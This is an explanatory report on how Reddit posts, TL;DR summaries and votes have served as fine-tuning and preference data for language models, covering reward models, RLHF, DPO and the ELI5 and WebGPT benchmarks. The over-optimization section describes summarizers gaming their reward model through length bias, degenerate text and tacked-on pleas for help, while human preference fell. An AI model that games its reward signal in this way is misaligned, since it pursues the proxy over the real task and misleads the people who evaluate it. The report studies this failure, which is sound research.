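# Reddit posts and votes as preference and fine-tuning data for language models

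## What does Reddit offer that can be used to train a language model?

Reddit is a discussion website, founded in 2005, where people post in topic communities, reply to one another and vote each contribution up or down. For March 2026, Reddit reported more than 100,000 active communities and over 25 billion posts and comments. People who build language models, which are programs that write text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time, have trained models to imitate what Reddit users wrote and have hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They have also used the votes, which are cheap to collect but hard to interpret, as a record of which of two answers people liked better.

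### A thread, from post to votes

A thread begins when a user submits a post to one of Reddit's communities, called subreddits. Their names start with "r/", as in r/AskCulinary, the subreddit for cooking questions. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit under its own rules. In one r/AskCulinary thread, a user asks for the best way to take raspberries apart, down to the individual seeds. The user has been using tweezers and has about ten pounds of fruit to get through that weekend. One reply suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down the connective tissue in citrus. Another says that raspberry stains on a dress almost disappear within weeks, which doesn't seem to answer the question. Stanford researchers used this pair of replies as the sample record in the 2023 documentation of their Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP).

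Both replies are top-level comments, which respond to the post itself. Users can also reply to comments, and to those replies, so a thread grows into a tree. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, explain that Reddit ranks a comment only against its siblings, the comments with the same parent. A comment deep in the tree quite often has a higher score than the one above it. This is a reason to use only top-level comments in a dataset, because they all respond to the same post and a reader can sensibly compare them.

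Any registered user can cast one upvote or one downvote on a post or comment. The score is upvotes minus downvotes. SHP's scores include an extra 1 for the vote a comment automatically receives from its author, so a comment that nobody else has voted on has a score of 1.

A Reddit score doesn't show how many people voted or how they split. In July 2014 Reddit removed the separate upvote and downvote totals from its pages and kept only a net figure, which Glenski and Weninger describe as semi-accurate. A net score of 10 might mean ten upvotes and no downvotes, or 500 upvotes and 490 downvotes. The SHP records include the share of upvotes for each post, but only the score for each comment. They also don't show how many people read a comment without voting.

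Each comment also has a timestamp, which matters because of how Reddit orders comments. Unless a reader picks another order, votes decide which comments come first. *What Is Reddit?* describes a simple version of this, with the highest-scoring comments at the top. People see early comments first, and those comments have had the most time to collect votes. A good late comment can stay near the bottom because few readers scroll that far. When Glenski and Weninger ran their experiments, Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments by default, and popular posts could draw thousands.

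In 2009 Reddit introduced a sorting method named "Best" to deal with this, which considers both the proportion of upvotes and how much evidence there is for that proportion. The cartoonist Randall Munroe explained it to Reddit's users with an example that appears in Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009). A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote, for a score of 9, may rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, for a score of 20. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *new best comment sorting system*, the method treats the votes so far like an opinion poll, as a sample of the votes the comment would get if everybody saw it. "Best" changes the order of comments on the page but not their scores, which are what dataset builders usually take.

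### How a developer uses examples and preferences

A developer starts with a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer gathers example responses and trains the model further to assign them a higher probability. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with this kind of imitation. The training objective doesn't distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as a slightly different choice of synonym. It also rewards the model for imitating poor examples along with good ones.

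Preference data addresses this by recording comparisons. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. The developer trains a reward model on many such pairs. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs by taking a supervised fine-tuned model and adding a final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. This report calls that number the reward, to distinguish it from a Reddit score.

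The link between rewards and labels is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If response A has reward $r_A$ and response B has reward $r_B$, the predicted probability that A is the preferred one is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and the loss for one pair, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{the labelled winner is preferred})$$

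with the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model gives the Pectinex comment 1.5 and the comment about stains 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that Pectinex is the preferred answer. If the label agrees, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the label favours the stains, the model had given that outcome only 27%, and the loss is about 1.31. Equal rewards would mean a 50% prediction and a loss of 0.69 whichever way the label went. Training adjusts the model to bring the average loss down over all the pairs, and a confident mistake pulls on it harder than a confident success does.

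The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both would change nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary (Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0). The label records only which response won, not by how much. When the labels come from Reddit, a pair with scores of 900 and 30 therefore counts as much as a pair with scores of 12 and 11, unless the developer filters or weights the data.

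With a reward model in hand, the developer can use it to train the language model itself. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes a response, the reward model assigns it a number, and a learning algorithm makes high-reward responses more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

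Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the supervised model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the first probability rises relative to the second. It keeps the output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A developer can also use a reward model without training the language model further, by generating several responses and outputting the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-N sampling.

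Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same Bradley–Terry loss directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward with $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Minimizing the loss makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. With either method, anything the language model learns at this stage about what people want comes from the labels, so it matters a great deal who supplied them.

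### Where the judgment comes from

Developers don't need labels to train a model to imitate Reddit text. Many Reddit users end a long post with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), their own short summary, so the post and its TL;DR can serve as an example of summarization. The ELI5 dataset, which researchers at Facebook released in 2019, contains questions and long answers from r/explainlikeimfive and similar subreddits. The WritingPrompts dataset pairs story ideas from the subreddit of that name with the stories that users wrote in reply. Developers may use scores to choose which texts the model should imitate, but supervised fine-tuning trains it on one target at a time, without comparing targets.

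Reddit posts with TL;DRs have also been used to build a preference dataset, with labels from paid raters rather than Reddit votes. Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, released 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They collected several summaries of each post, some from their models and some the poster's own TL;DR, and sent pairs of them to raters recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labelling services Scale and Lionbridge. The raters chose the better summary in each pair. Reddit votes could hardly have supplied these labels, because voters never saw the models' summaries and their votes applied to the whole post, not just the TL;DR in it.

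SHP uses Reddit votes as labels. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits. Each example has a post, two top-level comments and a label for the comment that Reddit users collectively preferred. The builders inferred this preference from scores and timestamps, without paying anyone to compare the comments.

A TL;DR comparison and an SHP record each have a prompt, two responses and a label, so the same training code will accept either. People wrote all of the responses in SHP, while models wrote many of the TL;DR summaries. The labels were also produced differently. A TL;DR label comes from a rater who was given instructions and read two summaries of the same post. An SHP label comes from the votes of some of the people who visited a thread, and the number of visitors is unknown.

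### Why developers want votes

The main argument for using votes is that they save the expense of hiring raters. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took "thousands of labeler hours", plus a lot of the researchers' own time to maintain quality. They wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. SHP has about six times as many pairs and was built without any hired raters. A single post with ten comments can provide up to 45 pairs, while a paid comparison provides one.

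Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *WorldPM* that forum votes are useful because there are so many of them. They regard the difficulty of collecting enough human annotation as a main obstacle to studying how preference models improve with more data, and forum users have already voted on enormous numbers of answers. They credit Askell and colleagues (2021) with an earlier version of the idea, which was to train first on plentiful forum votes and then on a small set of careful human comparisons. Their own main run used 15 million vote pairs, all from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The Reddit set they built for comparison had 800,000 pairs, so the main run is evidence about forum votes in general rather than about Reddit.

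New data on Reddit votes will soon be harder to get. Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* that Reddit will close the public interface that outside programs use to request its data. Reddit also licenses its data to AI developers, including OpenAI, so companies with such a deal may be less affected than academic groups. Everyone else will probably have to rely on the older collections for longer than their builders expected.

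### What a vote pair predicts

Cheap vote labels can substitute for paid comparisons only if the two mean roughly the same thing, which isn't obvious. A reward model trained on paid comparisons estimates how likely a rater is to choose response A over response B. If the model is trained on vote pairs instead, the 73% in the worked example estimates the chance that A ends up with the higher vote total on Reddit. Many people may have contributed to that total, but the label doesn't show that any of them compared the two comments, and a voter may have read only one. Pew Research Center describes a vote as a way for users to indicate their opinion of something they have read, and that opinion could be agreement, amusement or gratitude as well as a judgment of quality.

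Voters can also see how others have voted. According to Stanford's documentation, public scores influence later voters, so the collective label may differ from the one users would produce by voting independently. A model trained on SHP may therefore do badly at predicting preferences that people form without seeing a score.

Paid raters don't give purely private opinions either. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs to apply the researchers' standard for a good summary and kept checking that they did. But that standard is written down, and each rater applied it to both summaries. It is an open but testable question whether a person asked alone, and shown two Reddit comments with the scores hidden, would choose the higher-scoring one.

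## How did Reddit's TL;DR summaries become a test case for learning from human feedback?

In their 2017 paper, *TL;DR: Mining Reddit to Learn Automatic Summarization*, Völske, Potthast and colleagues described a dataset built from the TL;DR summaries that Reddit users add to their own writing. They searched a large crawl of Reddit for posts and comments with a TL;DR and split each into two fields, one for the summary and one for the rest of the text. The copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, has 3,848,330 such pairs, though most descriptions of the corpus put the number at about 3 million.

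TL;DRs were attractive because Reddit users had summarized their posts in new words. Most summarization datasets of the time were extractive, meaning the summaries reused sentences from the source, so a program could do well by copying. In slides for a summarization contest, Webis (2019), the research group that distributes the corpus, also lists the drawbacks of TL;DRs: slang, abbreviations, a lot of noise and no tight control over what kind of summary a user writes.

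### From three million posts to 123,169

Stiennon and colleagues discarded most of this corpus before using it in their experiment. They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates and all comments, and kept only posts from a list of subreddits they thought a general audience would understand. They also removed posts with titles beginning "Edit" or "Update", which often make sense only alongside an earlier post, posts on topics such as suicide or graphic sex, and posts longer than 512 tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model processes. That left 287,790 posts. Reinforcement learning needs posts but no example summaries, so they used all of them for that stage.

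For supervised fine-tuning, which also requires the summaries, the researchers discarded TL;DRs that contained too much profanity or began with "Edit", "Update" or "P.S.", and kept only those between 24 and 48 tokens long. This left 123,169 posts with TL;DRs, about 5% of which they held back for validation.

The researchers limited the length of the TL;DRs because a longer summary can cover more of a post, and a rater may prefer it for that reason alone. Keeping them within one range let the researchers compare them with model summaries of similar length. The limit also removed many poor summaries, since TL;DRs under 16 tokens were usually bad. When the researchers later ran their reward model on the TL;DRs they had filtered out, it predicted that the odds of a rater preferring one were about 1.6 times lower than for those they had kept. So the TL;DRs used in this experiment were already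 a selection of Reddit's better ones.

About two thirds of the training set concerns relationships of some kind, and posts from r/relationships alone make up 54%. Another 13% comes from r/AskReddit, 7% from r/tifu (for embarrassing stories), and 0.1% from r/Cooking.

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts instead of the more common choice, a dataset of news articles called CNN/Daily Mail, because simple copying did poorly on the posts, which made them a harder test. On CNN/Daily Mail, raters gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7, and gave the dataset's own reference summaries 5.54. The copied sentences were about 50% longer, but they still scored higher, at 5.68, after adjusting for length. This surprised the researchers, who went through the 20 cases out of 143 in which raters had favoured the copied sentences by three points or more. In 13 of them the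 reference summary left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were "highlights" from the news sites, which editors often write for people who have already seen the headline.

### What the paid raters did

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, had already trained summarizers on human feedback. The raters tended to favour summaries that copied from the post, so the models produced summaries that pleased the raters but not the researchers.

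Stiennon and colleagues therefore put new raters through paid training. For some practice comparisons, a rater immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. In the main task, a rater first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This brought out ambiguities that someone who had just read the post would miss. The rater then compared the two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The instructions gave most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, followed by clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style.

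The comparisons were still hard. In one post on r/weddingplanning, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will cry while trying on dresses in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One model summary mentions both the dresses and the bridal party, but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but mentions only the crying and the mother-in-law. Raters preferred the first by four votes to three.

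On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time; chance agreement would be 50%. Across the training data, two raters agreed on 72% of pairs. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, so some of the agreement must come from settling on a shared standard. Taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This gives some support to pooling many people's judgments, as votes do, although these raters worked separately and Reddit's voters can see the running score. The researchers still usually collected only one label per pair because they preferred to have more pairs.

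In about 28,000 of the 64,832 comparisons, one of the two summaries was the TL;DR by the post's author, and in the rest models wrote both. The training set that people download today is larger, with 92,858 comparisons according to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024).

### Better than the authors

The researchers worked in rounds. In each one, people compared summaries from newer models, and the researchers retrained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Reinforcement learning alone took about 320 GPU-days for the larger of their two main models, which had 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

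The researchers measured success by win rate, the percentage of cases in which a rater preferred the model's summary to the Reddit poster's own TL;DR. A 13-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate TL;DRs won 43% of the time. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback won 61%, and a 6.7-billion-parameter version won roughly 70%.

A model that imitated the Reddit posters perfectly would write summaries as good as theirs and win about half the time, so 43% was already close to the limit for imitation. Making the model bigger could close only that small gap, while the models trained on feedback were trained toward a different goal and could do better than the posters.

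Some of the feedback models' lead came from length, as they had learned to write summaries near the top of the permitted range. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the rater's choice from which systems had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected result for summaries of equal length. The correction lowered the win rates by about 5 points, leaving the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%. Length also accounted for around a third of that model's advantage over an imitator of the same size.

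Raters separately scored individual summaries out of 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback earned a 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts and 20% for the model trained to imitate those summaries. The biggest improvement was in coverage, or how much of the important information the summary included.

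The researchers also tested the models on CNN/Daily Mail articles, with no training on news. The larger feedback model averaged 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for the model trained to imitate TL;DRs and 5.4 for one trained on the news summaries. Its summaries averaged 175 characters, while the news-trained model's averaged 300. This is good evidence that the raters' preferences weren't only about relationship posts. The result is less impressive, though, because using the first three sentences of each article as its summary scored 6.23.

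### How good were the TL;DRs as targets?

Before experiments like this one, researchers mostly graded a summary by its resemblance to a reference. The standard measure, ROUGE, counts overlapping words and phrases, and it predicted raters' preferences poorly on Reddit posts. For pairs of summaries from the imitation models, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one raters preferred about 57% of the time. For pairs from the feedback models, it did no better than chance. Raters preferred the feedback models' summaries to the imitation models' even though they scored slightly lower on ROUGE, so past a certain point, closer resemblance to the post author's own summary stopped making a summary better.

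An example from Huang and colleagues suggests why. A 22-year-old with a girlfriend of five years has feelings for a friend and asks how to get rid of those feelings. The poster's TL;DR is a string of fragments beginning "long relationship; fell in love with an other person; admitted it". This is adequate under the post, but Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that conveys the post to somebody who can't read it. That reader wouldn't learn how long the relationship had lasted or that the poster was asking for help. The reward model scored the TL;DR −1.66 and a feedback model's fuller version 2.87. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference means a 99% chance that a rater would choose the model's version.

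Reddit users had not written their TL;DRs to be judged against other summaries, so their losses don't show how well people do when they know the criteria. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired experienced annotators to write ideal summaries of posts from the same dataset, also with a limit of 48 tokens. Human evaluators preferred the paid summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time, with a standard error of 3.2 points.

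Evaluators preferred paid writers' summaries to the original posters' 72% of the time, and preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the posters' roughly 70% of the time. This suggests the model was perhaps about as good as a paid writer who was trying, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different evaluators and different posts. That still seems a fairer description than "better than humans".

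Stiennon and colleagues knew their own experiment had a related gap. They had paid for the comparisons but got the TL;DRs for free. For a fair test, they would have had to spend as much on well-written summaries and train a model to imitate those, which they couldn't afford.

Scheurer and colleagues ran a smaller, partial version of this test. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 5,000 of the paid summaries, but its summaries beat the paid writers' only 28.9% of the time. Another version, fine-tuned on summaries that a model had revised in response to annotators' written criticisms, won 31.3% of the time. They describe this as surprising, since the paid summaries were generally better than the revisions, but each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference may be due to chance. It seems clear that good targets weren't enough by themselves. The team matched the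 paid writers, with a win rate of 50.8%, only when they also generated 64 summaries per post and used a reward model trained on human comparisons to pick the best.

### What happened when the reward model was pushed too hard

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust their reward model by training a series of summarizers against an earlier version of it, varying the strength of the penalty for drifting from the supervised model. With light optimization, raters liked the summaries more. With further optimization, the predicted preference kept rising while raters' actual preference fell, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. Optimizing for ROUGE led to the same kind of decline, but sooner and from a lower peak.

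The researchers also looked for specific faults. Raters had edited some summaries to improve them, and when the edits made a summary shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The model had learned a bias towards length. When the researchers compared a post's title with the same title written twice, the model scored the single title higher only 58% of the time.

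To test the reward models, the researchers took TL;DRs from r/tifu, where people tell embarrassing stories and aren't looking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller model gave the altered version a higher reward about two thirds of the time, while the larger one mostly favored the original.

Something similar appears in later work with other models. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, noticed several summaries that ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked that. Huang and colleagues had a badly over-optimized model that ran its words together without spaces but still ended by saying that opinions and advice would be greatly appreciated. The mix of subreddits is probably the cause. Most posts in the dataset come from people with relationship trouble, so a plea for help is very often the right way to end a summary.

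That last model was one of two failures among the smallest models in the study by Huang and colleagues. Both earned higher rewards than the other runs of that size, even after the penalty for drifting. But an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses, chose their summaries over the Reddit posters' own less than 20% of the time. The team used the same penalty strength as Stiennon and colleagues, 0.05, so a setting that works for one model isn't necessarily safe for another.

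### A standard place to try new methods

By 2024, TL;DR was one of the most popular benchmarks for RLHF, according to Huang and colleagues. They used it because its posts and summaries are short, which makes training quick, and because bad summaries are easier to spot than errors in, say, 800 lines of generated code.

Lee and colleagues at Google used the TL;DR data to test whether human raters were necessary. They gave PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose language model, a post and two candidate summaries, had it reason about which summary was better, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". Because the answer sometimes depended on the order of the summaries, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. PaLM 2 Large picked the summary in the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56%.

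These AI labels matched the human ones 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73–77% agreement among the people in the original project, but they had kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident, and those are presumably easier. Their training results are more convincing. They trained one summarizer with the AI labels and another with the original raters' labels, starting from the same small imitation model. Human evaluators preferred the first summarizer to the imitation model 71% of the time and the second 73%, which isn't a statistically significant difference. In a direct comparison, the two summarizers tied. The team estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as hiring people.

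Length also had a large effect here. The two trained models' summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, while the imitator's averaged 132. Correcting for length lowered the models' win rates against the imitator from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, which removed more than half of their improvement over it. The model trained on AI labels still did about as well as the one trained on human labels.

Lee and colleagues also tried the vote pairs in SHP. After the length correction, neither human nor AI labels meaningfully improved on the supervised model there. They mention this only briefly, so it's hard to say whether the votes or something else in the setup caused it.

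Huang and colleagues wanted to find out whether anyone outside OpenAI could reproduce the original result. Their paper lists more than 20 implementation details that affect it, some of them tiny. For example, many programmers use one special token both to mark the end of a text and to fill empty space in a batch of examples. Training then ignores that token, and the model may never learn to stop writing. The team used Pythia, a family of openly available models, and ran everything four times at each of three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). Larger models again did better, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the Reddit posters' own nearly 80% of the time. The judge this time was GPT-3.5, and its preference for the trained models' summaries grew with their length. The team couldn't tell whether GPT-3.5 was biased toward long summaries or the longer ones were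 better, but at any given length the models trained on feedback still beat those trained only to imitate human summaries.

### Reading a win rate

Put side by side, the win rates from these papers look like a league table:

| Study | Summaries | Opponent | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 13B model, imitation only | Reddit authors | People | 43% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B model, human feedback | Reddit authors | People | 61% |
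| Scheurer and colleagues | Paid writers | Reddit authors | People | 72% |
| Scheurer and colleagues | GPT-3, revisions and best of 64 | Paid writers | People | 51% |
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 XS, AI labels | Reddit authors | People | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 XS, human labels | Reddit authors | People | 80% |
| Huang and colleagues | 6.9B model, human feedback | Reddit authors | GPT-3.5 | Nearly 80% |

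These win rates aren't directly comparable, because the opponents and judges differ and none of the figures is corrected for length. After learning from revisions, GPT-3 won 31% of comparisons against paid writers, while the 2020 imitation model won 43% against the Reddit authors. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds across the two sets of comparisons, GPT-3's 31% would be equivalent to about 54% against the Reddit authors.

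A win rate is most useful within a single experiment, where two systems start from the same model and the same judges compare their summaries of the same posts. Lee and colleagues changed the source of the labels and kept nearly everything else fixed, which makes the tie they found informative. Over-optimization is also easy to spot on this benchmark, since anyone can read a 30-word summary and see that it has gone wrong.

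The TL;DR task is much less useful for judging how good a current model is. The TL;DRs that Reddit users wrote are easy to beat, and a win rate against a weak baseline flattens out as models improve. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1 in reward gives a win rate of 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Starting from 50%, three equal improvements in reward therefore add 23, 15 and 7 points. The posts have also been public for years, so a current model's pretraining data may well include them and their TL;DRs.

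The task is also narrow. To do well, a model only has to compress up to 512 tokens of somebody's personal story into 48. It doesn't have to handle a long document, check a claim against another source or answer the poster's question. The training procedure is now used far beyond this task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, still describe RLHF in the same three stages and call it a predominant approach to aligning language models with human preferences.

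## Are highly voted answers and stories good examples to imitate?

An answer or a story on Reddit is a comment with its own score, unlike a TL;DR. A developer who wants a model to write good explanations can therefore train it to imitate the highest-scoring answer to each question. The votes then only determine which answers the model imitates, and a chosen answer that scored 5 counts as much as one that scored 5,000.

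### How researchers collected ELI5 and WritingPrompts

Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) built the *ELI5* dataset from questions on r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for explanations that a five-year-old could follow. They kept a question if it and at least one of its answers each had a score of at least 2, which left about 272,000 questions. They used the highest-scoring answer to each question as the reference, the text that a model should learn to produce.

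A score of 2 is a low bar. The researchers describe it as two more upvotes than downvotes, but if the score includes the automatic vote from the answer's author, as SHP's scores do, an answer needed only one net upvote from somebody else. In 37% of the threads only one answer qualified, so votes weren't used to choose between qualifying answers there. A sample record on Hugging Face asks why water at room temperature feels colder than the air around it. The shorter of its two answers ranks first, with a score of 5 to the other's 2, though both correctly explain that water draws heat from the skin faster than air does.

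The model receives the question and a "support document", and must write the answer. Fan and colleagues made each support document by searching a July 2018 web crawl for the 100 most relevant pages, excluding Reddit, and extracting the passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question. The support documents average 858 words, while the reference answers average 130. About 45% of the questions ask "why" and 27% ask "how", so a name or a date is rarely a sufficient answer.

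The researchers read 500 of the reference answers and judged that 94.5% fully addressed the question. Models of the time did far worse. Human evaluators preferred the reference to the output of every trained model in at least 85.5% of comparisons, and the researchers rated only 19% of their best model's answers as fully accurate. When asked how jellyfish function without brains, that model wrote that "they don't even know what to do with their bodies". Imitating the top-voted answer was a sensible goal in 2019 because a model that succeeded would have been much better than existing ones.

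The version on Hugging Face also covers r/askscience and r/AskHistorians, with 131,778 and 98,525 training questions, and runs to August 2019.

A year before ELI5, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin collected three years of prompts and stories from r/WritingPrompts for *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018). They removed deleted posts, announcements, comments from bots and moderators, and stories under 30 words, which left 303,358 stories. The model is given a prompt, such as "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest", and has to write a story. Prompts average about 28 words, and the human-written stories average 735.

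These cleaning steps don't include a minimum score, so WritingPrompts is a cleaned sample of what people posted on the subreddit, and a story that nobody upvoted is as much a training target as the most popular one. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) reports 97,223 prompts, with an average of 2.8 stories each in the training set. Votes could have identified a favourite story for many prompts, and other researchers later used story votes in this way to build preference pairs.

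### What the ELI5 benchmark was measuring

By 2021 ELI5 was also a benchmark. KILT, a collection of tests, included a version of it in which systems look up Wikipedia articles, and a public leaderboard ranked their answers. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer built a system that topped this leaderboard, then examined the result critically in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021).

Their system had a retriever that found seven relevant Wikipedia passages and a language model that read them along with the question and wrote an answer. As a control, the researchers replaced the passages with random ones when the system was answering. Its word-overlap score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. People preferred the answers written with relevant passages 40% of the time and those written with random passages 33% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. When the model was set to vary its word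 choices more, people slightly preferred the answers written with random passages, 37% to 31%. The benchmark was a test of both finding and using information, but a system could rank first on it without using the information it found.

Fan and colleagues had a similar problem with stories. Their simpler models tended to make little use of the prompt, because learning which words usually follow one another is much easier than learning how a story relates to its premise.

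For ELI5, Krishna and colleagues found another likely reason. They had crowdworkers compare 300 validation questions, which are meant to be new to the model, with the seven most similar training questions for each. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and all of them had a training question on a similar topic. ELI5's builders had tried to prevent this by holding out questions that shared few distinctive words with any other, but people can ask the same thing in different words. A model can therefore do well by recalling an answer from its training data. The language model in this system was pretrained on books published before 1919, yet it could generate text about shielding electronics from solar flares, presumably because it had learned about this from ELI5's training answers.

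The leaderboard measured answers with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, which Stiennon and colleagues had found unreliable for summaries. Krishna and colleagues submitted some deliberately useless answers to see how they would score. The table shows the validation scores, along with those of RAG and BART + DPR, two earlier systems that also retrieved documents.

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
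| RAG | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question itself, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest answer by a Reddit user | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Repeating the question five times scored higher on ROUGE-L than both earlier systems, because the question contains the right names and nouns and longer answers get higher ROUGE-L scores. The leading system's answers also outscored answers by Reddit users, although people preferred the Reddit users' answers 68% of the time and the system's only 14%. Two good explanations of what causes traffic jams may have few words in common, so resemblance to any one answer is a poor measure of quality.

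None of this makes the Reddit answers bad training targets. The overlap between questions and the failure of ROUGE-L make progress hard to measure, but the human comparison strongly favoured the Reddit answers. One example in the audit does suggest a problem with imitating them. Asked why almost all boats are white, the system gave a rambling answer and then added "Edit: I forgot to mention that the other answers about visibility" were also true. There were no other answers, and the model hadn't edited anything. Reddit users write for a thread, where they can read the earlier replies and add what those left out. A model trained on comments taken out of their threads learns these habits along with the answers.

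### WebGPT against the top-voted answer

Later that year, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) compared a much stronger model's answers with the same kind of reference answer. The OpenAI team gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser in which it could search, follow links and save quotations before writing an answer with references. They blocked results from Reddit and Quora so that the model couldn't copy answers from there.

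The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations of hired people answering questions, mostly from ELI5, with the same browser. The team then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers and trained a reward model on most of them. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and output the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred this version to one trained only on the demonstrations 68% of the time, so the reward model helped considerably.

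Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. They had long instructions for these comparisons and spent about ten minutes on each. A rater read both answers with their references, rated how trustworthy the sources were and marked how well they supported each claim, though most of these steps were optional in 90% of comparisons. The rater then chose the more useful answer overall, giving the most weight to avoiding unsupported claims. Raters only had to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported an answer's claims, and didn't have to research the facts themselves.

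Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers. Reddit users rarely cite anything and had never seen the detailed rating criteria, so to keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers. They also hired new raters who didn't know the detailed instructions and gave them about a page of simpler ones. The raters judged which answer was easier to follow, which would be more helpful to the asker, and which was more accurate, using a search engine where necessary. They preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time, with ties counted as half a win for each side. Counted the same way, the leaderboard system of Krishna and colleagues had won 23% of the time.

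If the two sets of comparisons were on the same scale, the Bradley–Terry formula would imply that raters prefer the demonstrators' answers to the top-voted Reddit answers about 64% of the time. The scales aren't quite the same because the raters had different instructions, but a preference for the demonstrators' answers is plausible. Demonstrators were paid, had a search engine, and spent around 15 minutes on an answer, while a Reddit user may have typed one from memory. Paid writers had a similar advantage over the Reddit users who wrote the TL;DRs.

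As with the TL;DRs, a model that imitated the highly voted answers perfectly could only have tied with them, and by 2021 that was too low a target for a model with a search engine and a reward model. Many ELI5 questions also only ever get a few low-effort answers, as Nakano and colleagues point out, so even if votes pick out the best one, it may still be poor.

The WebGPT paper treats the 69% preference for its answers over Reddit's with caution and describes the comparison with demonstrators as more meaningful. Even without references, WebGPT's answers didn't sound like Reddit, so raters could probably tell the two apart. Some Reddit answers relied on links that raters were told not to open. People also go to r/explainlikeimfive for original, simple explanations, which raters weren't asked to look for. Voters and raters could therefore both have been right even when they disagreed, for example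 if voters rewarded a clever analogy and raters preferred a thorough summary.

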